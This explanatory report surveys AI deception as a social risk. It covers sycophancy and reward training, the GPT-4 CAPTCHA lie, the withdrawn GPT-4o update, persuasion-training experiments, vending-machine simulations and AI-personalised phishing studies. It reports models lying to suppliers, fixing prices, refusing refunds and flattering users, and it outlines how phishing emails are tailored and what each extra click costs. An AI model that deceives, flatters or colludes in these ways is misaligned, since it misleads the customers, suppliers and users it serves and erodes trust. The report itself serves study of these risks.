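# Deceptive AI systems as a risk to society: fraud, election manipulation and inconsistent answers to different users

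## What counts as deception by an AI system, and why it is called a social risk

AI deception is behaviour by an AI system that systematically causes false beliefs in others and serves some purpose other than the truth. Researchers use the term for cases such as a scammer phoning someone in the cloned voice of a relative, a chatbot inventing an excuse to get a job done, or a chatbot agreeing with a user who is wrong. They call this a risk to society because it could make fraud cheaper, distort elections and leave people who ask the same question with contradictory answers.

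### Language models and what shapes their answers

Most of these cases involve a language model, the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that writes the replies. A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge collections of human writing. Tarsney (2024) explains in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that it can pick up facts in the process and learn to simulate some human reasoning. When a user asks something, the model scores the possible next words, one is added to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. No step in this process checks whether the answer is true. Models sometimes present made-up claims as certain, a fault known as hallucination.

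After this stage, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so companies train it further. In preference training, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and the model is rewarded for giving answers like the ones they pick. Often a second model, trained to predict those choices, judges the answers instead. Because the reward depends on approval, the model can also be rewarded for wrong answers that people approve of.

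System prompts and memory also affect what a user sees. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a company or operator gives the model before the user writes anything, for instance to act as a shop's sales assistant and recommend only the shop's goods. Memory carries information about the user, such as their job or religion, from earlier conversations into later ones. Both become part of the text that the model continues, so two people can type the same question and unknowingly give the model different text to continue.

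### A definition by effects

An influential definition comes from the survey *AI Deception*, which Park, Goldstein and colleagues released as a preprint (2023) and later published in revised form in the journal *Patterns* (2024). The journal version defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to bring about some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Under this definition, a system deceives if it regularly behaves in ways that produce false beliefs, and if that behaviour makes sense as a way of promoting the outcome. The definition does not require the system to literally believe or want anything.

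Park and colleagues distinguish this "learned deception" from honest error, such as a chatbot's confident mistake, and from deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person. A person who makes a deepfake on purpose is deceiving someone, but Park and colleagues argue that the AI system itself isn't systematically manipulating anybody in either case.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes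 in the supplement. The user reads the same sentence in all three cases, but on Park and colleagues' account the first is an error and the other two are deception.

The boundary of deception is less clear than this suggests. Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition but still count the uninformed guess as deception. The 2023 preprint classed a model's repetition of common misconceptions as deceptive, on the grounds that the model optimises for predicting text and not for being right. The *Patterns* version no longer lists imitation as a kind of deception, and in it Park and colleagues concede that "systematic" is subjective and that they use their definition more as a guide than as a consistent standard. Deepfakes also return in the preprint's discussion of actual harm, where cloned voices and sexual deepfakes are among the main examples of fraud.

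### Three routes to a false belief

For judging social harm it helps to sort cases by whose purpose the false belief serves.

Sometimes a person uses an AI system as a tool to deceive others. Callers have used AI to sound like a victim's relative and ask for money. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the deceptive aim in such cases belongs to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for its effect. But the human's aim can be hard to find. Tarsney imagines a political campaign that has a model write and send individual text messages to voters. Some of the messages may contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knew about or intended.

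A system can also deceive people to achieve a goal it was given, even when nobody told it to lie. The best-known case involves GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a testing group, asked it to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Park and colleagues note that a human evaluator gave GPT-4 hints several times when it got stuck, but they say nobody suggested the lie. The episode is decent evidence that a model can come up with a useful lie by itself, though the hints make it weak evidence that GPT-4 could have completed the whole task alone.

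The last route is sycophancy, in which the system misleads by pleasing the user. In a 2022 experiment that Park and colleagues describe, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of a user and then a political question. The biography did not state the user's opinion on that question, but the models tended to give the opinion one would expect from someone with that background. A Democrat, for example, tended to get an answer in favour of gun control. Because such an answer is an opinion rather than a false statement, the user's false belief is more likely to be about the answer itself, if they take it for a balanced judgment that anyone else would also have received.

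*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines sycophancy as output that affirms a user's stated beliefs regardless of whether they are correct, so the definition does not require an intention to flatter. The paper measures sycophancy by adding a wrong belief to a question and checking whether the answer shifts towards it.

### The case for a social risk

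Park and colleagues argue that AI aids fraud by letting criminals tailor deceptions to particular targets and do so at scale. A con artist working by hand usually has to choose between studying one victim closely and sending the same crude message to thousands. If a model can do the tailoring, the criminal no longer has to choose. Their examples include voice calls that imitate relatives or business associates, extortion with sexual deepfakes, and convincing emails and web pages, produced quickly and cheaply, for phishing, which is tricking people into handing over passwords or money.

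They describe two dangers to elections. Someone could use AI to produce fake news articles, divisive posts and deepfake videos tailored to individual voters. Someone could also impersonate election officials and send registered voters false instructions about how to vote, which would harm those voters without changing their opinions. Tarsney adds that models can simulate large numbers of people on social media and so give a false picture of what the public thinks. He also doubts that rival campaigns will cancel each other out, since one party might gain a real advantage just by getting a better system a few months earlier.

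Park and colleagues base their argument about division between groups on sycophancy and on a second finding by Perez and colleagues, that models answered factual questions less accurately when the user's profile described a "very uneducated" person. They reason that if people on the left and the right each get agreeable replies, their existing loyalties may harden as they come to rely on chatbots for searching and writing. If people with less schooling get worse answers, their beliefs and values may drift away from those of more educated people over the years. People may also be less inclined to check an answer that pleases them, which would help false beliefs last. The survey by Park and colleagues has a further category, loss of human control, which includes systems that deceive their own developers during safety tests.

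In 2023 most of this was a forecast, and some parts had better evidence than others. Fraud had real victims, but the evidence was mostly press reports of separate cases, with no estimate of how much fraud AI was responsible for. The election passage is nearly all about what AI "could" do, and it relies partly on a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he was nervous about AI's effect on future elections. The polarisation argument was based on an experiment that measured models' answers, so any effect on people's opinions was a guess. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, a 2026 review, still puts fraud and political misinformation at the top of its list of risks, and says experiments suggest that models are already roughly as persuasive as untrained people.

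### Whether a system without intentions can deceive

Many philosophers and some computer scientists think "deception" is the wrong word for what AI systems do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical view, that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. If I give you the wrong train time because I misread the timetable, I have misled you but not deceived you. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude that an agent with no beliefs "can't really mislead", and they note that a language model's beliefs, if it has any, are far less stable than a person's. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly requires the deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while giving out a false one. When the *Patterns* article came out, Michael Rovatsos, a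 professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, told Science Media Centre UK that AI systems optimise with whatever options they have and "have no concept of deception". His comment also appeared in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024).

Shkolnikov illustrates the critics' worry with an imaginary program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will announce that it is going to trade and keep quiet about it. This looks like a cover-up, but the silence results from a coin flip, not from what silence would lead anyone to believe.

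Park and colleagues have two replies. The first is that under functionalism, which defines a mental state by its part in producing behaviour, today's systems may well have beliefs and goals of a sort. Even if a model is only playing a role, it can slip into deceptive roles unexpectedly. The second reply, which matters more for society, is that the dispute over beliefs and goals need not be settled first. For limiting harm, they say, the relevant question is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a human.

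Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head", and that a rule about mental states would be very hard to apply to machines because there is no agreement on whether they have any. He proposes calling a statement deceptive if it moves people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. This definition would also cover true statements that mislead by selection, as when a news channel reports only the crimes committed by one group.

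*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a middle position, a test by Ward and colleagues that defines intention through behaviour. Roughly, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if another course of action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the CAPTCHA example, if GPT-4 would have had no reason to mention its eyesight to a worker already certain of dealing with a human, then the purpose of the excuse was to create that false belief. An experimenter can test this by varying what the worker believes, without settling what kind of thing GPT-4 is.

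For fraud and elections, defining deception by its effects seems good enough. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI voice on the phone is harmed whether or not the system had intentions. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm without a deceptive mechanism behind it, and calls Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risk. But leaving intention out of the definition makes it easier to forget the people involved, as Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London complains. He argues, in another of the UK comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain, that whoever gives these systems their goals is part of the system.

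The definition is less useful for deciding what to do about a misleading answer. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that definitions based on observable behaviour do not consistently distinguish deception from error, and the two need different remedies. Better data and better-calibrated confidence help against error but may do little about a system that produces falsehoods because they are rewarded.

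Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, try to restore the distinction without reintroducing intention. Their definition, which draws on the study of animal signalling, counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby gives the sender an actual or potential benefit. Park and colleagues require neither the action nor the benefit. To rule out hallucination, Chen and colleagues also ask whether the falsehood becomes more likely as the reward for it grows, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver believes and does. By these tests, a habit of inventing references wherever they win trust would count as deception, but a single invented reference that happens to impress one user would not.

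These conditions also have problems. The comparison with the sender's "own" belief relies on the sender's mental state, which a definition by effects was supposed to avoid. In an AI-written scam the money goes to the scammer, so the benefit condition works only if we treat the scammer as the sender. Chen and colleagues do allow for intention where someone's hostile goals are explicit. They also admit that the basic signalling account works less well for deception that continues and adapts over time, or that involves many receivers and institutions. This limitation matters for elections and for chatbots that millions of people consult, since both involve many receivers.

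## How training for approval or success produces misleading answers

Chen and colleagues propose, as one test for deception, checking whether a falsehood becomes more likely as the reward for it grows. During training, companies reward chatbots for answers that people like, and a shop or a campaign could reward a model for messages that win customers or votes. Either kind of training can lead a model to make false statements that nobody asked for, if false statements are sometimes rewarded more than true ones.

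### From raters' choices to the finished chatbot

Preference training starts with a model that can already follow instructions reasonably well. Raters, often paid contractors, choose between pairs of its answers. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers in the raters' place, until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then answers a large number of new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any mistake that raters made consistently is now part of the scoring, and no person has to read the answers at this last stage.

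To get from choices to scores, engineers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater picks A is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give an even chance. The formula also works in reverse. If a share P of raters picks A, the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

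The last stage also needs a brake. A chatbot that chased the score alone would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty, and a small beta means a weak brake. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the score minus beta times ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the standard result:

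new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / beta)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a user believes that a supplement cures anxiety and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot can give an agreeable answer or an accurate one, and raters pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those ratings scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If beta, the setting that limits how far training shifts the chatbot from its original behavior, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A chatbot that used to choose evenly between the two now gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the accurate one.

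The result depends heavily on beta. With beta at 1, the chatbot would copy the raters and agree 60% of the time, and with beta at 0.5 it would agree 69% of the time. The starting point matters less than one might expect, since at a beta of 0.1 even a model that began by agreeing only 20% of the time would end up agreeing about 94% of the time. The same arithmetic would have made the chatbot accurate 98% of the time if 60% of raters had preferred the accurate answer, which is part of why other training can reduce sycophancy.

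This toy example assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' 60% preference exactly, and that training continues all the way to the best trade-off, whereas engineers normally stop well before that. Real raters also respond to length, tone and clarity, and companies add other rewards, such as for answers that a program can check. So 98% isn't an estimate for any actual chatbot. Even so, optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

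### Whether raters really reward agreement

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed, for example in how well written they were, and then worked out which traits predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the strongest predictors.

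Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for its chatbot Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each held by an imaginary user, with several possible replies. The model rated a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction about 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still rated the agreeable reply higher nearly half the time. Human raters similarly preferred a good correction most of the time, but less reliably as the misconception became harder to spot.

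This makes the 60% in the example more believable for some questions than for others. Raters who know that the Earth orbits the Sun will mark down a chatbot for agreeing with a user who says the opposite, but raters who know nothing about anxiety supplements have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds, and may well share the user's mistake. Preference training should therefore do the most damage on questions whose answers ordinary people can't check, which are also the questions they are most likely to ask a chatbot.

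Preference training only partly explains sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during this training and others did not, and that the model was already somewhat sycophantic before it began. This may be because the internet text used to train models includes many examples of people agreeing with each other. The chatbots in these experiments are also from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, although companies still train models on people's preferences.

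### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

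According to OpenAI, the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in routine tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the good test and trial results.

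This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the account fits the mechanism well. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so a model that pleased people too much would do well on both. It is mildly reassuring that users noticed within days, but they noticed because the flattery was absurd. A model that slanted its answers only slightly towards what each person wanted to hear would be much harder to catch this way, since any single answer could look fine.

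### Training to win customers, voters and followers

Models can also be rewarded for things other than a rater's approval. A company could train a model on which advertisements sell, and a campaign could train one on which messages win support. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of training in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants.

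The study tested two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model read the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote a pitch for it. In the election task, it turned the biography of a real congressional candidate into a campaign statement. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

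Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of 20 invented people, each with a short biography. Each one read two competing messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose a message. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to produce more text like the winner, including the reasoning that came before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

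El and Zou counted deception by giving GPT-4o the original source and the finished message and asking whether the message misrepresented the source. They ran this check three times and averaged the results. GPT-4o mostly agreed with the labels they gave 100 examples by hand, though it missed some cases.

El and Zou's headline results are 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The customers and voters were simulated. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means that customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time. The sales and election figures also pair the gain from one training run with the increase in deception from another, so the table shows both figures from the same run.

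| Task | Model and method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
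| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Even that increase is doubtful, because most of it comes from one low reading before training. In the three rounds of checking, GPT-4o flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's.

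The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable. The share of misleading posts nearly tripled, and the three readings barely varied. But Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training for the same task.

The falsehoods were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, where the article said at least 78. A rater who saw only the post could not have noticed. The trained models also made campaign statements more hostile, for example by adding an attack on the "radical progressive left", which El and Zou counted separately as populism.

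El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more contests, and populism and misleading sales pitches again rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends a good deal on the audience, and a figure like 22.3% shouldn't be assumed to hold for every election.

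El and Zou also tested the sales task on real people, showing them pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People said they would be more likely to buy from the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to people, but it doesn't show that lies persuaded them. Only 2.6% of pitches were misleading, so nearly all of the extra wins must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered honest.

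The deception in this experiment therefore looks more like a by-product of training than a strategy. The training rewarded whatever won, the audience couldn't check claims against the source, and there was no penalty for inventing details. El and Zou accept that real customers may know better and punish invented claims, which could weaken the effect. Real customers can also return a product that doesn't match its description, such as a watch case that isn't silicone, but voters have no such remedy. Researchers have since found in separate experiments that training models to persuade people about politics makes the models less accurate.

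### Models told to maximise profit

El and Zou changed how their models were trained, whereas Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, gives finished models a goal. Its tests are less useful for finding out where dishonest habits come from, but they show what some of the most capable models do when a lie would help them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers are dishonest. The system prompt tells the model that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. A separate competition, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models at the same location, where they can undercut, email and trade with each other.

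Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs needed a way to tell lies from mistakes. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is stricter than El and Zou's, which would also count honest mistakes.

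Some of the lies were quite elaborate. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were what its previous distributor had charged. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

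Refunds were the other main problem. Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, refused most refund requests. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, went further and listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year, according to the website Claude World. It also won a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought only from them.

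Honesty has varied from one Anthropic model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reports none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still joined in fixing prices. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next model was again inventing a lower quote from a rival distributor. Claude Opus 5 then proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but continued to lie to suppliers.

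OpenAI's models moved the other way. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, and Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied. But GPT-6 Sol, tested in September 2026, was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

If lying were the main source of profit, the honest models should have earned less. The next table shows the average balance of models after a year of running a machine alone. The last column covers everything the firm and press reports describe, including the arena.

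| Model | Average solo balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | none found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | none found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | none found |

Neither the model that earned the most nor the one that earned the least lied, so general competence probably matters more to earnings than honesty does. The two are hard to separate in the case of Opus 4.8, which stopped lying and earned much less than Opus 4.7. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, neither of which honesty requires.

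Press reports have sometimes confused these solo balances with results from the arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents $11,182 as Opus 5's result in a competitive year when it made up supplier bids and ignored complaints. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat its rivals with the same sum. That sum is Opus 5's average balance when it had no rivals. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 came second in the July arena round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The mistake makes the cartels and broken agreements look like the reason for a record score, but Opus 5 set that record alone and lost the round in which it colluded.

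### What a simulated business can show

Nobody lost money in these tests, and the models may have known it. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If the models thought they were playing a game and following its rules, their lies don't necessarily show that they would be dishonest in real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work. But suspecting a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing deal because it was risky and "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it generally declined such deals more from fear of the consequences than on ethical grounds. The tests could therefore overstate or understate how much these models would lie to a real supplier.

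The poker comparison is also weaker than it looks, because poker players have agreed to be bluffed and the simulated suppliers had not. Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later fixed prices in the same run, reasoning that it could pass as "market stabilization". This is at least evidence that the model could identify the conduct as wrong and still produce an excuse for it.

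Tests with real people and money have so far shown incompetence more clearly than dishonesty. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom where journalists manipulated the AI agent in charge into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the firm had by then put seven real vending machines in company offices, with AI agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Customers like these can complain to the staff and can trick the agent in ways no simulation covers.

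Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, has models invent businesses and run them for profit in the real world. In the first results, from December 2026, three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, which removed two obvious opportunities for misconduct. The 77-hour test was also too short to show much about how an agent treats suppliers over a year.

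The instructions can't fully explain the lying. The prompt never told the models to lie, and models with the same task behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra made the most money under those instructions without a single lie. Still, it is unsurprising if a model treats honesty as optional when told that only its bank balance counts, and a sensible business would also tell its agent to obey the law and pay refunds that it owes. But adding a line about honesty would not necessarily solve the problem. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, and in the main experiment harmful messages still became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

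## How AI does the work of a scammer

When a criminal uses an AI system for fraud, the criminal supplies the intent to deceive and the system does some of the work. The added danger depends on which tasks the system can do and whether those tasks limited fraud before.

Most frauds involve finding a target, making contact, building trust, impersonating someone and taking the money. A phishing email can make contact, build trust and impersonate someone in a few lines. In romance-baiting, teams of scammers spend weeks on those steps, building affection or friendship before steering the victim into a fake investment. AI now does part of the first four steps, while people still do most of the work of taking the money.

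| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searches the web and writes a profile of each person | Choose which group to attack |
| Making contact | Writes a different message for each person | Set up accounts and sender addresses |
| Building trust | Translates, polishes and drafts replies | Run the conversations and decide whom to drop |
| Impersonating someone | Copies voices and swaps faces on video calls | Choose whom to imitate and what to ask for |
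| Taking the money | Little, according to insiders | Press victims to pay, run fake investment sites, launder the proceeds |

### Researching people and writing to them

Generic phishing sends everyone the same message, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Tailoring takes research, so criminals have used spear phishing sparingly. According to one industry estimate, it makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches.

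That estimate appears in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026). They tested whether AI can do the research and writing needed to phish thousands of people at once. Their field experiment covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular training against phishing.

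The system started with only email addresses. It searched the web for each address and downloaded the top five pages. Small, freely available language models then extracted what the pages said about the person, wrote a short profile, chose a believable sender and composed an email, usually about something like a conference or research collaboration. The researchers read every email before it was sent and removed four, but they didn't improve the rest.

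The researchers found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. They sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 of these, and a phishing expert wrote emails by hand to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got a generic email, either a password notice based on earlier training exercises or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Anyone who clicked the link reached a page about phishing.

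| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3,653 | 144 | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, the basis for the other two rates, it would be 10.4%. AI's fluent writing can't explain the gain by itself, because the generic email written by GPT-4o did no better than the generic email written by a person (3.7% against 4.1%).

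Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. This figure matches their total for all personalised emails, including those the expert wrote. Together, the personalised emails drew 354 clicks from 3,276 emails, or 10.8%, which is about 2.74 times the 3.9% baseline. For the AI emails alone, the ratio is about 2.6.

Even that is probably too high, because most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online and may differ in other ways, such as having inactive accounts. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 (5.9%) clicked. AI-personalised emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often. This is the fairest comparison, and the difference is still too large to put down to chance. But part of it may come from the subject of the emails, since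 a conference invitation may be more attractive than a password notice.

More information about a person did not make the AI emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% for those with the longest. Generic emails had a click rate of 5.5% among people with long profiles, so personalisation added little for that group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models' emails stuck less closely to the facts about a person when the profile was longer. People with a large online presence may also receive more invitations from strangers and be warier of them.

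*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that how well the details in a phishing email fit the target matters more than how many there are. In its survey, 180 American workers rated how convincing they found phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using one of four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the average rating by only 2.4 points out of 100. Details that matched a person's routine made the emails more convincing, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants knew that all the emails were fake, so their ratings don't show how often they would click at work.

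The Braunschweig experiment probably understates what an attacker could achieve elsewhere. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small models instead of the best available. They also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, which no criminal could do, but this helped them less than it seems, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

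### Why a smaller study found a click rate of 54%

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported far higher click rates among 101 participants. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures.

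The participants were volunteers, mostly students and others around universities, who had signed up for a $5 gift card. They had stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so an email offering a research position in their field was close to what they expected. The staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, had instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even the ordinary phishing emails got three times as many clicks as the generic ones in Braunschweig, which suggests that these volunteers were more likely to click on anything.

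The AI system's task was also easier because it used stronger models and the sign-up form helped it find the right person. It produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

Heiding and colleagues found that individually researched AI emails did about as well as a single email that human experts wrote for the whole group, inviting students from all fields to apply for research jobs. They conclude that AI performed on par with human experts, but it only matched one good message sent to a well-chosen audience. In Braunschweig, where the expert researched each person, the expert's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. Each group in Heiding and colleagues' study also had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

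The 10% from Braunschweig is therefore the better guide to what happens when criminals write to people who aren't expecting them. But both studies used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap with the human expert.

### What a click costs and what it is worth

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising emails for all 3,310 targets at $150. The number of extra clicks this buys is the number of targets times the difference between the two click rates:

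3,310 × (0.100 − 0.039) ≈ 202

That is about $0.74 per extra click, or about $1.10 using the fairer generic rate of 5.9%. The paper's itemized costs come to less than $150: $20 for web searches and about $100 for fifty hours on a rented processor. This produced 4,010 emails at about $0.03 each.

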